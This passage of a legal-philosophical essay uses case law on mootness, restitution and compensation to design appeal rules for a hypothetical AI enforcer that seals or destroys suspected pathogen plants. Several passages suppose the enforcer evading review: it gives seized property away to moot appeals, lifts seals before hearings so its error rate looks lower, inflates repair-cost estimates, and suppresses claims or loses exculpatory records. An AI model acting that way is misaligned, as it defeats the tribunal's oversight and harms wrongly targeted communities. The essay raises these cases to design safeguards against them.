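The father eventually lost in December 2013, when the Eleventh Circuit, in *Chafin v. Chafin*, accepted the finding that his daughter's home was Scotland. She was four when her mother filed the petition and at least six by the time of the ruling. The Convention's target for deciding whether to return a child is six weeks.

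### Copies of two tapes

Part of the loss in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) was permanent, unlike in *Chafin*, where a court could in principle undo what had been done. A court clerk in Los Angeles had two tapes of conversations between Church officials and their lawyers in July 1980. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, wanted the tapes for an investigation of the Church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, and a federal judge ordered the clerk to hand them over. The Church appealed but failed to get a stay, and the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court decided it had nothing left to rule on.

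The Supreme Court disagreed, again unanimously. In its opinion, which FindLaw publishes, the Court conceded that a court cannot "withdraw all knowledge" from agents who have listened to the tapes. But it said a court can order the agency to return or destroy its copies, and that possessing them was a continuing invasion of the Church's privacy. The justices left open whether a court could also forbid the IRS to use what its agents had learned. The Ninth Circuit put the case back on its schedule in *United States of America v. Frank Zolin* (1993).

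This is a counterexample to premise 3, because the loss of secrecy was strictly irreversible and the appeal survived anyway. An AI enforcer will cause many losses of this kind, since it has to read a community's private records to find out what a plant makes. A tribunal could order it to delete its copies and notes, and engineers could check that it had done so. But removing anything it had learned from the records through training would be much harder.

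### The memorial at Arlington

The Confederate Memorial, a 32-foot bronze monument, had stood in Arlington National Cemetery since 1914. Congress told the Defense Department to remove monuments to the Confederacy from its property, and a group of individuals and associations sued to keep this one. A judge dismissed their suit on 12 December 2023. Before the plaintiffs appealed, the Army removed the bronze parts and stored them. On 3 August 2024 it gave the memorial to the state of Virginia.

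The D.C. Circuit held in *Defend Arlington v. DOD* (2025) that the appeal was moot because Virginia now owned the memorial and was not a party to the case. The judges could not order the memorial back to Arlington without affecting Virginia's rights. The defendant, the Defense Department, still had the bronze in one of its facilities, for which Virginia paid an annual fee. Only the change of title prevented the court from ordering its return. The emergency motion for a stay that the judges cite dates from late September 2024, almost eight weeks after the gift.

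The challengers had also asked for a *declaration*, a ruling that the removal was unlawful, but the judges held that this request could not save the appeal. When a dispute over an isolated agency act becomes moot, a request for a declaration about that act normally becomes moot too. The request can survive if the person also challenges a continuing policy, but this complaint was only about the memorial and did not challenge the broader policy of following the commission that had recommended its removal. (German courts can sometimes declare an official act unlawful after it is over.) The plant's owners should therefore challenge the enforcer's method of reading shipping records as well as the demolition, because the enforcer will keep using the method.

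The removal turned out to be easy to reverse. In July 2025, four months after the ruling, the Army agreed to borrow the sculpture from Virginia and display it in the same section of the cemetery, according to Arlington National Cemetery's *Removal of the Confederate Memorial*. The granite base had stayed in place to avoid disturbing the surrounding graves. The Army expects the sculpture to be back in 2027. The Daily News' *Commission backs returning Confederate Memorial to Arlington National Cemetery* (2026) reports that a federal arts commission endorsed returning the sculpture to its original position but objected to the Army's plan to rename it and deferred a formal decision.

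The D.C. Circuit wrote that the memorial plainly "can never be removed from Arlington again". If the memorial returns there in 2027, the court will have been wrong.

So a case about a reversible action can be moot, even though the Church's case about an irreversible loss was not. A gift made the Arlington appeal moot. An AI enforcer could exploit the same rule without destroying anything, by sealing the plant and giving it to a neighbouring community that is not part of the appeal. The tribunal would then have nobody to give an order to. The mandate should prevent this by giving the tribunal authority over anyone who receives property under appeal.

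### Undoing work that someone has finished

American courts can undo a finished transaction when everyone involved is before them. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the memorial with *Lemon v. Geren* (2008), in which people sued to stop the Army from transferring a base to a state development corporation. The state had since sold the property to a private real estate trust, but the case was not moot because all the parties to the deal were in court and the judges could undo it if necessary.

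Courts can also undo what happens during a lawsuit. In a 1981 case between the Federal Trade Commission and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, the D.C. Circuit ordered the parties to restore the situation that existed when the trial court refused an injunction. The Supreme Court had said in 1891, in a passage Roberts quotes in *Chafin*, that a court keeps the power to correct what was wrongly done as long as the parties and the case are properly before it.

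By this reasoning, finishing a construction project doesn't in itself make a challenge moot, because a court can still order the owner to alter the building, stop using part of it or pull it down. Even if builders finish the White House ballroom, for instance, a plaintiff with standing could still ask for one of these remedies. A judge might still refuse to order demolition, and judges will be more reluctant the more the building cost.

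If the tribunal can order an enforcer to rebuild whatever it dismantled after the owners filed their appeal, the enforcer also loses most of its incentive to hurry. Without that power, an enforcer that starts early can leave too little of the plant for a stay to save. But the tribunal has to be willing to give the order and the enforcer has to be able to carry it out, and neither is likely if the enforcer has destroyed the only copy of a cell line.

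### Disputes that end and may start again

One of the two main exceptions to mootness in American courts covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too quickly for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same person must reasonably expect to face it again.

Judges apply this exception sparingly. In *Morehouse Enterprises, LLC v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2025), a gun dealer and two advocacy groups challenged a "zero tolerance" policy under which the bureau sought to revoke dealers' licences for certain first violations. The bureau dropped the policy in 2025, after a change of president. The challengers argued that the case wasn't moot because none of the bureau's recent policies had lasted more than 19 months, which was too short for any lawsuit to finish, and because the bureau could change its mind again at any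 time. The Eighth Circuit answered that the exception is typically for policies that are "virtually certain" to come back, and it thought this one virtually certain *not* to come back under President Donald Trump. That reasoning doesn't cover later presidents, so if one of them revives the policy, the challengers will have to sue again from the beginning.

An AI enforcer that demolishes a plant in ten minutes will always act too quickly for a full review, so the first condition would be easy to meet. The second is harder, because owners can say that the enforcer will misread their shipping records again if they plan to rebuild, but not if they have lost everything and given up. This is true even if ten other communities with similar records are next. A tribunal designed from scratch could drop the requirement that the *same* appellant be at risk, which would let the first community's appeal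 protect the others.

The other exception is for *voluntary cessation*, when a defendant stops doing what the lawsuit is about. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. By his account, two FBI agents told him there that he was on the No Fly List, which stops people from boarding flights to or within the United States. They offered to help get him off the list if he would inform on members of his mosque, and he refused. He says the authorities in the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him, and that one interrogator told him the FBI had asked for it.

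Fikre sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and told the court that the case was moot. An official later swore that the government would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The justices unanimously held that this did not make the case moot. The official's promise covered what Fikre had already done, but not what would happen if he went to the same mosque again or refused another request to inform. A defendant who voluntarily stops the challenged conduct has the "formidable burden" of showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. Under a weaker rule, a defendant could stop when sued, get the case dismissed, and start again, repeating this until it had what it wanted. In *Morehouse* the bureau met the burden, largely because it had acted on the president's order and not in response to the lawsuit.

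Voluntary cessation is mainly a problem with reversible measures, because a demolition can't be withdrawn. An enforcer that seals plants can unseal one the day before a hearing and seal it again a week later. Even an enforcer that doesn't plan to reseal could distort the record by giving up weak cases. Suppose it seals 100 plants, ten of which are innocent, and lifts the seals on eight of the innocent ones before their hearings because it expects to lose. If the tribunal dismisses those appeals, it decides 92 cases and finds two innocent owners. The enforcer then appears to be wrong about 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. A tribunal that checked the enforcer's probabilities against its own rulings would be badly misled, so it should decide these cases anyway, or at least count them as errors.

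### Equitable mootness

A court may decline to give relief even when it has the power to, as American judges sometimes do in bankruptcy cases under a doctrine called *equitable mootness*. A company that can't pay its debts may keep operating under a court-approved plan that sets what each creditor receives. A creditor can appeal against the plan, but the company starts to carry it out unless a court grants a stay. The company pays people, hires staff and signs contracts, and a court may later refuse to reopen the plan because so many others have relied on it.

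The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware and two neighbouring states, considers whether relief would "fatally scramble" the plan or significantly harm outsiders who justifiably relied on it, according to Quinn Emanuel. It also considers whether the appellant sought a stay. Faegre Drinker's *The Viability of the Equitable Mootness Doctrine in the Third Circuit* explains that routine business under a plan, such as hiring and signing ordinary contracts, isn't enough to make an appeal moot. The argument for the doctrine is that a supplier who sells to the reorganised company has done nothing wrong and shouldn't lose money because a lender wins an appeal two years later.

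Critics have attacked the doctrine for decades. In 1994 Judge Frank Easterbrook said he was banishing the term from the Seventh Circuit's vocabulary, as Law Journal Newsletters (2015) recounts. The Third Circuit adopted the doctrine two years later by seven votes to six, and Samuel Alito, who later joined the Supreme Court, led the dissent. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause urged her colleagues to abolish or reform it in her concurrence in the Third Circuit's *In re One2One Communications, LLC* (2015). She objected that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorises it. Federal courts have a duty to decide the cases before them, and the doctrine lets them avoid some of the hardest ones.

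A month later the Third Circuit ruled on two creditors' challenges to the reorganisation of the Tribune media company. CA3blog's *New opinions* reports that the court found one challenge equitably moot but allowed the other, because that challenge would neither disrupt the reorganisation nor harm anyone who had relied on it. Despite the criticism, every federal appeals court that hears bankruptcy cases has applied the doctrine, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Third Circuit judges debate the future of equitable mootness*.

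The doctrine can reward people for finishing quickly, much as the ballroom's builders gained from working through the court case. The Fifth Circuit limited this in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C* (2024). In 2020 the mattress maker Serta made a deal with some of its lenders and left out others. Its later bankruptcy plan promised to cover the favoured lenders' losses if the deal led to litigation. The excluded lenders appealed, and the other side argued that the appeal was moot because the plan had already taken effect. The judges called equitable mootness a "judicial anomaly", according to WilmerHale's *Serta’s (Un)Surprising Take on Equitable Mootness* (2025). They cut the promise out of the plan and left the rest in place. ABI's *Fifth Circuit Holds that Equitable Mootness Doesn’t Protect Parties to the Appeal* concludes that the people who write a plan can't structure it to make an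 appeal equitably moot. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to ElevenFlo's *Serta Simmons Bedding*.

Equitable mootness doesn't support premise 3, which is about what a tribunal *can* do. But if the tribunal adopts such a doctrine, the appellant still gets no relief, and the tribunal would be most tempted to adopt one in the valley case. By the day of the ruling, the cost of returning the valley's people has risen to 110 units because of the new families in the earlier example. Those families may have done nothing wrong either. A tribunal that looks only at the total might refuse to move anyone.

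The tribunal has better options. It could announce when the appeal begins that anyone who moves into the valley may have to leave again, which would discourage most newcomers and weaken the claims of those who come anyway. In bankruptcy, an appellant who fails to seek a stay bears much of the risk that others will rely on the plan, but scattered and frightened people are poorly placed to bear that risk. The tribunal could also follow the Fifth Circuit and grant only part of what the appellants want. For example, it might return the empty half of the valley, or the burial ground and the meeting hall, and let the new families keep their houses.

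### What a tribunal could still order

The weaker premise, that a late ruling can give the appellant only a little, is true only in some cases. It is least convincing for the valley, where people can usually go back if someone makes room for them.

The plant's owners have lost more, but an enforcement action has consequences beyond the demolition. In *Chafin*, the order to return the child led to a bill for $94,000, and an Alabama court relied partly on the finding behind that order when it upheld the dismissal of the father's custody case. The finding that the plant made a pathogen might similarly lead to a fine, a ban on rebuilding, and a permanent note in the enforcer's files. The tribunal can cancel all three. The note may matter most. Suppose the owners build a new plant. Without the note, the enforcer would put the probability of guilt at 10 percent and leave the plant running. If the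 note raises the probability to 40 percent, the enforcer will seal the plant, and the owners will lose 5 units every 30 days.

The Church of Scientology wanted the tax agents to forget what they had learned, which no court could make them do. With the technology, the enforcer's knowledge is an advantage, because the community wants its designs back and the enforcer must have studied them before deciding that they broke a rule. If it kept a copy, the tribunal can order it to hand the copy over. If it didn't, it may still remember enough to redraw many of the designs, probably better than a human inspector could.

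An appeal over the technology would be closest to moot if the enforcer had also erased everything it knew about the designs and the last engineers had died. Even then, the enforcer's ban on the technology would be in force, and the tribunal could lift it for anyone who wanted to start again.

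## Restoration and compensation

Premise 3, that a late ruling can give the appellant nothing, is false wherever somebody is able and obliged to rebuild the plant or pay for it. Defenders of the premise can still reply that money doesn't make up for some losses, or that in practice nobody pays. Both replies have some historical support.

### Restore first, then pay

In July 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, which it had recently divided with Germany. A treaty between the two countries prohibited such seizures, and Germany sued on behalf of the German companies that owned and ran the factory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled on payment in September 1928. By then both sides agreed that Poland couldn't practicably return the factory. The court held that a wrongdoer must undo the effects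 of its illegal act as completely as it can. It must first restore what it took. If it can't, it must pay what restoration would be worth, plus compensation for any remaining loss.

The judges refused to cap the payment at the factory's value on the day of the seizure. A state that lawfully expropriates a factory owes a fair price for it, but Poland had no right to take this factory even if it paid. If Poland owed only the fair price, an unlawful taking would cost no more than a lawful one. The court therefore asked experts what the factory had been worth in 1922, what it would have earned since, and what it would be worth in 1928 if the companies had kept it and perhaps expanded it. The two governments settled about ten weeks later, and the court cancelled the experts' inquiry.

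Suppose an epidemic doubles the value of vaccine plants in the month after the demolition. The enforcer would have owed the owners 100 units if it had had a right to buy the plant, but under the Chorzów rule it owes them 200.

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, put the same order of remedies in its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 35, a state that commits a wrong must re-establish the earlier situation unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restoration over compensation. The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. A state doesn't have to restore property that no longer exists, but political and administrative obstacles don't count as impossibility. A state that can restore only part of what it took must restore that part. When burden and benefit are hard to weigh, the injured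 state's position prevails, and in most circumstances it may choose compensation instead of restoration.

These rules may suit an AI enforcer better than they suit states. If the enforcer can rebuild the plant for 20 units instead of paying 100, it could hardly call the burden disproportionate. It would still owe the owners for lost production, because the Commission's definition of restitution covers only putting back what was there. In the valley, the enforcer might point to the families who have moved in since. The Commission allows a tribunal to consider such people but asks whether they acted in good faith and without notice of the claim, and newcomers whom the tribunal warned on the first day had notice.

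However, the rules apply only to wrongful acts, and an enforcer that relied on good but misleading evidence may not have acted wrongfully. Under Article 27 of the same set, a state with a valid excuse, such as necessity, may still owe compensation for material loss, but the article doesn't specify when. An AI enforcer's mandate would have to specify this, since the innocent owners in the plant case suffered this kind of loss.

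### The same ends or different ones

Whether payment makes up for a loss depends partly on what the payment lets people do. Robert Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (2010, first published in 1989) distinguishes compensation that replaces people's *means* from compensation that displaces their *ends*. An artificial leg gives someone another way of walking to the same places. A Mediterranean cruise might leave a bereaved person as happy overall as before, but only by giving them something else to enjoy.

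Goodin distinguishes the two cases, though a welfare economist might not, because both people end up as well off as they were. He argues that people are entitled to go on pursuing the goals they have chosen. If the state forces someone to exchange one project for another, it disrupts the life they were building and overrides their choice, even if the new project is just as good. Selling a person's house without telling them is wrong for the same reason, even at a price they would have accepted.

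Goodin concludes that compensation can make an otherwise wrongful policy legitimate only if what is lost can be replaced. The state should still pay for irreplaceable losses after they happen. For example, it is right to give £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers, but wrong to use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

The plant calculation did something similar when it counted the owners' loss as 100 units before the enforcer acted. For the plant this seems acceptable. With 100 units the owners can buy the same equipment and make the same vaccine, so the payment replaces their means. (A cell line that existed only in their freezers is an exception.)

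The technology is harder to classify. If the community used it to purify water, outside engineers can install a different purifier, and people will have clean water again. But if the community invented the technology and built its schools and workshops around it, a purifier replaces only part of what the community lost. A purifier that only the enforcer can repair would leave the community dependent on the enforcer, so the tribunal should order one that the community can run and repair on its own.

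For the valley, payment would mostly help people pursue other things in life, not restore what they had lost. When a British commission was planning a third London airport, it asked residents what sum would make up for having to move, and 8 percent said that no sum would. A skilled interviewer might have got a figure out of them, since few people would turn down £5 million for a £5,000 house, but they would still have lost their neighbours.

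In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, which is about small island states that the rising sea may destroy, Madock (2021) goes further and argues that both kinds of compensation fail for a lost homeland. Madock attributes historical, personal and sacred value to a homeland, and warns that offering people different ends may add to the harm. Unlike a drowned island, the enforcer's valley still exists. Returning it would make up for the loss better than any substitute, so offering money is a poor excuse for not giving it back.

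The weak point in Goodin's distinction is that an end can be described broadly or narrowly. Another valley will do if the valley's people want "to farm together", but not if they want "to farm where their grandparents did". An enforcer would prefer the broad description because it makes nearly everything replaceable, so the appellants should be the ones to describe their ends.

### Buying the right to destroy

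"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, gave lawyers their standard terms for this problem. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants something must get the owner's consent and pay the owner's price. Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy it without consent if they pay a value set by a court. A stay gives the plant's owners something close to property-rule protection during the appeal. If the tribunal can only award money afterwards, they have liability-rule protection.

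Calabresi and Melamed defend liability rules for cases where bargaining would break down. If a town needs land from a thousand owners to make a park, each owner can hold out for a larger share of the gain, and the park may never be built even though everyone could have profited from it. The case for a liability rule is stronger for the plant, because its owners may be making a pathogen and should not have a veto.

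"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" (1972) described a rule that courts had hardly used, under which neighbours can stop a nuisance if they pay for the losses that stopping it causes. The Supreme Court of Arizona adopted such a rule the same year. A developer had built a retirement town out towards an existing cattle feedlot, and the smell reached the new houses. The court ordered the feedlot to leave and the developer to pay for the move.

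The objection to a liability rule is that it lets an enforcer buy the right to break the rules that protect communities, since it may destroy things as long as it pays for them. Robert Nozick discusses the general problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asks why people should not be allowed to violate each other's rights if they compensate their victims in full. One of his answers is that people would fear having an arm broken even if they were sure of being paid, and paying the victims does not compensate everyone else who was afraid. Another is that full compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so whoever forced the exchange keeps all the gains from it.

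Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief must face a penalty greater than the price of the goods, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking things. The size of the extra amount matters most when victims seldom collect compensation. Suppose the enforcer cares about the harm from a release and about whatever it has to pay innocent owners. If they always collect, its average loss is 10 units if it destroys the plant and 2.3 if it seals it (1.8 for the risk of a release and 0.5 for lost production). If only one innocent owner in ten collects, the average loss falls to 1 for destroying the plant and 1.85 for sealing it, so the enforcer destroys it. Multiplying every award by ten restores the original comparison. The extra money could go into a fund for other victims, so that owners don't profit from a demolition.

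Nozick allows people to forbid an action that is only risky, but he requires them to compensate the person they restrict. A man with epilepsy, for example, might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive to protect themselves, they must compensate him, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. The compensation covers the disadvantage of not being able to do something that most people do, not every loss that follows from the prohibition.

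This reasoning applies well to a sealed plant. At a release risk of 1 percent, sealing the plant lowers the expected harm from 18 units to 1.8, so the neighbours gain 16.2 units of safety. They can pay the owners 5 units for a month's lost production and still gain 11.2. But Nozick's duty to compensate covers only people who might cause harm, so a community that was in fact making the pathogen has no claim under it. Any payment made before the ruling must therefore be recoverable if the community is found guilty.

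### Osirak and Bikini

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about how much the reactor would have helped. Twelve days later the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack and recognised that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". The resolution did not set an amount or a deadline, or make anyone responsible for collecting payment, and Israel never paid Iraq for the reactor.

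The Council could collect money when its members wanted to. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it set up a commission that took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and by January 2022 the commission had paid out $52.4 billion. The victims of the invasion had the support of a powerful coalition and a source of revenue that the Council could divert, both of which Iraq had lacked in 1981.

In 1946 the United States moved all 167 people of Bikini Atoll away so that it could test nuclear weapons there, and went on to explode 23. Some returned in the early 1970s, after American officials had declared the atoll safe, but had to leave again in 1978 because they had absorbed too much radioactive caesium from local food. The United States later put about $110 million into a trust fund for cleaning up and resettling the atoll, and agreed in 1986 to pay another $75 million over 15 years.

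In 2001 the Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands awarded the Bikinians a further $563 million: about $278 million for the lost use of their land, $251 million for restoring it and $34 million for hardship. The tribunal had the authority to make the award but could pay only from what remained in a fund the United States had set up years before. It paid about $2.3 million, or 0.4 percent of the award. American courts dismissed a lawsuit for the rest, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

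In 2017 the US government gave up its control over withdrawals from Bikini's resettlement fund, as the local council had asked. The fund held $59 million at the time and about $100,000 by early 2023. The islanders had good reason to want control of their own money, but the change let officials spend what later generations would have needed to return to Bikini, which still has no permanent population.

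Contrary to premise 3, the Nuclear Claims Tribunal did, at least formally, identify the loss, price it and order payment. The Bikinians' experience supports the narrower claim that an award is worth little when the party that caused the loss also decides how much money is available to pay it.

### The Chagos Islands

Between 1966 and 1972 Britain removed the whole population of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean so that the United States could build a base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. *Mandarin & Ors v HM Commissioner for the British Indian Ocean Territory* (2026), a judgment of the territory's Supreme Court, gives an estimate of 1,400 to 1,700 people. British officials pretended that the islands had no permanent inhabitants. According to an internal minute of June 1966, admitting that there were any would have implied a population "whose democratic rights will have to be safeguarded".

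Britain paid Mauritius £650,000 for the Chagos islanders' resettlement in the early 1970s, but Mauritius didn't distribute the money until several years later. In 1982 Britain agreed to pay another £4 million, roughly £3,000 a person. Many islanders signed forms, some with a thumbprint, giving up any further claims. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case from the islanders, largely because they had accepted this settlement. The payment therefore made up for some of their loss but also ended their appeals. A tribunal could prevent this by treating any money that appellants accept before a ruling as part payment, whatever they have signed.

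Restitution was physically possible throughout, at least on the outer islands, which are more than a hundred miles from the base. Chagossians had the legal right to live there from 2000 until 2004, when the British government removed it by royal order. In court, the government relied on a study that had found the long-term cost of resettlement prohibitive. Documents that came out later cast doubt on the study, but in 2016 the UK Supreme Court refused, over two dissents, to reopen the case. An enforcer that assesses the cost of its own repairs could also rely on a doubtful estimate to avoid restitution, so the tribunal should appoint someone else to make the assessment.

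On 16 February 2026 four Chagossians landed on Île du Coin, an outer island with an abandoned church and derelict buildings. Officials served removal notices two days later, and the territory's court suspended the removals the next day. On 31 March its chief justice struck down as irrational the rule, set out in a 2004 order, that nobody has a right to live in the islands. The legal scholar Cormacain (2026), writing in *Mandarin*, agrees with the judgment and calls the order a colonial anachronism. Keystone Law, the claimants' solicitors, reports in *BIOT Supreme Court quashes removal orders in landmark Chagossian victory* that the court also quashed the removal orders and that the British government appealed. The appeal court heard the case in July and set 12 November for its judgment, according to allAfrica's *L'heure de vérité pour les quatre Chagossiens de l'île du Coin* (2026).

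Diplomacy might also return the islands. Under a treaty of May 2025, Britain would recognise Mauritian sovereignty and keep extensive rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years. Mauritius could resettle the other islands, and Britain would pay £40 million into a fund for Chagossians. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that the treaty has stalled because the United States withdrew its support and the British Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation. In early November the two prime ministers promised a joint plan before the end of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026).

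The Chagos case is relevant to the valley because it shows how long a reversible relocation can last when nobody with power wants to reverse it. Under the International Law Commission's standard, political obstacles like this don't make restitution impossible. But after half a century, a right to return is no longer enough to restore a community. Anyone who goes back to Île du Coin needs a house, clean water and a way to make a living, and the legal right to live there may come without any of these.

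### Permission to rebuild without money

An Indian case shows the same gap on a smaller scale. The city development authority of Prayagraj, in Uttar Pradesh, decided that several homes were illegal. It served the owners a demolition notice on Saturday 6 March 2021 and bulldozed the homes the next day, although the law gave the owners a right to appeal. Verdictum's *One More Case Of Bulldozer Justice* reports that one owner was a lawyer and another a professor, who lost an entire library.

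Four years later, the Supreme Court of India called the demolitions illegal in *Zulfiquar Haider & Anr. vs. State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* (2025) and said the cases "shock our conscience". At an earlier hearing, the court had suggested letting the owners rebuild, on condition that they demolish the new houses at their own expense if they lost their appeals. The owners said they couldn't afford to rebuild. On 1 April 2025 the court ordered the authority to pay one million rupees, then about $12,000, in each of the five appeals.

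The court awarded the money as costs, although Verdictum describes it as compensation, and left the owners free to sue for compensation separately. They would have to start another lawsuit to recover the value of their homes, even after four years and a victory in the country's highest court. The judges had offered restitution, but the owners would have had to pay for it themselves and risk losing it again. A tribunal that lets the plant's owners rebuild should therefore order someone else to pay for the rebuilding.

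### Three ways to make payment more reliable

One way to fund compensation is to collect the money in advance. Suppose an enforcer demolishes 50 plants a year, is wrong about one in ten, and owes 100 units for each mistake. It will owe about 500 units in an average year, and a fund of 1,000 units would be enough in about 99 years out of 100. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the enforcer has misunderstood how vaccine makers fill in shipping records, all 50 demolitions might be mistakes, and the fund would need 5,000 units.

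A deposit for each plant would avoid this problem. Before a demolition, the enforcer would deposit the plant's full value with the tribunal, which would return the money if it found the plant guilty. With 50 demolitions spread over a year and appeals that take 30 days, only about four plants would be under appeal at a time. The deposits would tie up about 410 units on average, less than half of the fund, while still covering every owner in full. To demolish all 50 on the same day, the enforcer would need 5,000 units in advance, which would give it a reason to reconsider. Deposits don't help when new evidence clears a community ten years later, so a smaller permanent fund would still be necessary. That fund could also cover emergencies in which a tank must be sterilised before a deposit can be made.

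Another way is to pay innocent owners without making them prove that the enforcer was at fault. A well-calibrated enforcer that acts only on strong evidence and is right nine times in ten may never have been careless, and a rule that required fault would then pay nothing to the owners it wrongly acted against. Germany pays people €75 for each day they spent in custody before a court cleared them, plus their financial losses, whether or not the judge who detained them made a mistake. It can refuse people who caused their own detention deliberately or through gross negligence. The plant rules would need a similar exception, or a community with a failing plant might make it look suspicious to collect 100 units from the enforcer. The draft treaty on superintelligence could adopt payment without fault quite easily, since the parties would not have to admit that a strike on credible evidence was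 wrong.

Payment can also begin while the appeal is pending. An advance in 2021 would have let the owners in Prayagraj rebuild or rent somewhere to live. English courts can order interim payments, but usually only to claimants who are likely to win. The plant's owners would get nothing under that test, because their chance of winning appears to be one in ten. The tribunal could instead pay for everyone's necessities immediately, such as housing and the wages of the plant's staff, and lend the rest against the owners' land. Some of the help should be in kind. If the tribunal sends the community vaccine from another producer during the first week, it may prevent children's deaths, which no later payment could reverse. Such help is also of little use to a guilty operator who wants money for a pathogen.

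### Who should pay, and how much

Nozick's duty to compensate falls on the people who gain from a prohibition. Here those are the communities that the enforcer protects, which could share the cost through a levy. If a hundred communities equally shared the cost of a wrongly demolished plant, each would pay 1 percent of it, including the community that lost the plant. A levy is fair if everyone gains about equally from enforcement and could be next to suffer a mistake. But it gives no particular person a reason to prevent mistakes, so those who can change the enforcer, such as its developers and the powers that wrote its mandate, should pay part of the cost. Anyone who deliberately supplied false evidence should pay first. The tribunal should hold the money and pass it directly to the appellants, unlike the first Chagos payment, which went through a government.

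The plant is easy to price because people buy and sell plants. For things without a market price, communities could set their own values in advance. Each community would declare what its valley is worth and pay an insurance premium in proportion, which would discourage it from naming an absurdly high figure. But people under-insure what they can't replace. Goodin mentions a church that had insured a £100,000 painting by John Constable for only £2,000. After a theft, the vicar explained that there was no point in insuring something nobody could replace. The valley's people might declare a low value for the same reason, and an enforcer that relied on their figure would treat the valley as cheap to clear.

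The amount people would spend to *prevent* a loss is often a better guide. In another of Goodin's examples, a woman would pay $5,000 to lower her risk of breast cancer from 10 percent to 5 percent. This implies that she values the loss at $100,000, although she might sensibly insure herself only for the medical bills. If a place still exists, the tribunal can largely avoid valuing its loss by awarding the cost of restoring it, as the Marshall Islands tribunal did with part of its award to the Bikinians. Engineers can estimate the cost of cleaning soil or rebuilding houses without deciding what a homeland is worth. If restoration is impossible, any figure will be partly arbitrary, but the tribunal should still name one, since the alternative is to pay nothing.

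### An enforcer that doesn't value money

A factory owner who has to pay for pollution has a reason to pollute less. Governments respond less predictably to having to pay damages. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in "Making Government Pay" (2000) that damages may do little to restrain officials, because they care about votes and the money comes from taxpayers. An AI enforcer may be even harder to influence with damages. It might have no use for money beyond its budget, and a system strong enough to police every community could presumably earn the 100 units back quickly.

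Compensation affects the enforcer's choices only if its objective includes the payments. Suppose it minimises the expected harm from a release plus *w* times the expected payment to innocent owners, where *w* is the weight its designers give to a unit of payment. On the earlier figures, with a release risk of 1 percent for an unsealed plant and 0.1 percent for a sealed one, its options are as follows.

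| Option | Expected harm from a release | Expected payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant running | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Seal it | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 + 0.5*w* |
| Destroy it | 0 | 10 | 10*w* |

If *w* is zero, the enforcer always destroys the plant, even if the compensation is raised from 100 units to a million. If *w* is between about 0.19 and 32, it seals the plant. Above 32, it leaves a dangerous plant running to save money. The natural weight is 1, which treats a unit lost by an innocent owner like a unit of any other harm. The designers could set *w* five times too high or too low, and the enforcer would still seal the plant.

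Counting payments would still be a mistake, because an enforcer can pay less without destroying fewer innocent plants. It could discourage owners from appealing, argue for low valuations or lose the records that would clear them. If the families from the valley were too scattered to claim, it would pay nothing for relocating them. The enforcer's objective should therefore include the owners' loss, as estimated by someone the enforcer doesn't control, whether or not anyone collects compensation. Appellants would still need the money, but the enforcer's restraint wouldn't depend on their getting it.

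## What a ruling can do when nothing can be restored

Suppose the enforcer has demolished the plant, nobody will rebuild it, and the compensation fund is empty. The owners then win their appeal. According to premise 4, the victory is worthless because it gives them nothing.

The ruling could still do four things. It would clear the owners' name, which matters because the enforcer has accused them of making a pathogen. It would make the enforcer explain its reasons, since the tribunal can't decide the appeal without the evidence and the enforcer's conclusions from it. It could correct the way the enforcer interprets shipping records before another community loses its plant. Along with other rulings, it would also build a record of errors that whoever wrote the mandate could use to narrow the enforcer's powers.

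A cleared name and an explanation benefit the owners. A defender of premise 4 can therefore say that the premise doesn't cover such an appeal, because it gave the appellant something. The other two uses are harder to exclude. Correcting the enforcer protects other communities even if the owners die before the ruling.

### German declarations about spent acts

An official act is *spent* when it no longer has any effect, for example because it was an order for a single day. Under section 113 of Germany's administrative court code, which juris publishes in English, a court declares a spent act unlawful if the plaintiff has a "justified interest" in the finding, but it doesn't order anyone to do anything.

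In April 2019 the Dortmund police banned a man from parts of the city for ten hours, on the day Borussia Dortmund played Schalke 04 at football. He sued about three weeks later for a declaration that the ban had been unlawful. Five years after the match, the Federal Administrative Court turned him away without deciding whether it was. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Verwaltungsprozessrecht; Polizeirecht* (2024) sets out the interests that count:

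- the plaintiff may face the same measure again;
- the measure damaged the plaintiff's reputation;
- the plaintiff plans to sue for damages;
- the measure seriously interfered with a basic right, and measures of its kind end too quickly for a full lawsuit.

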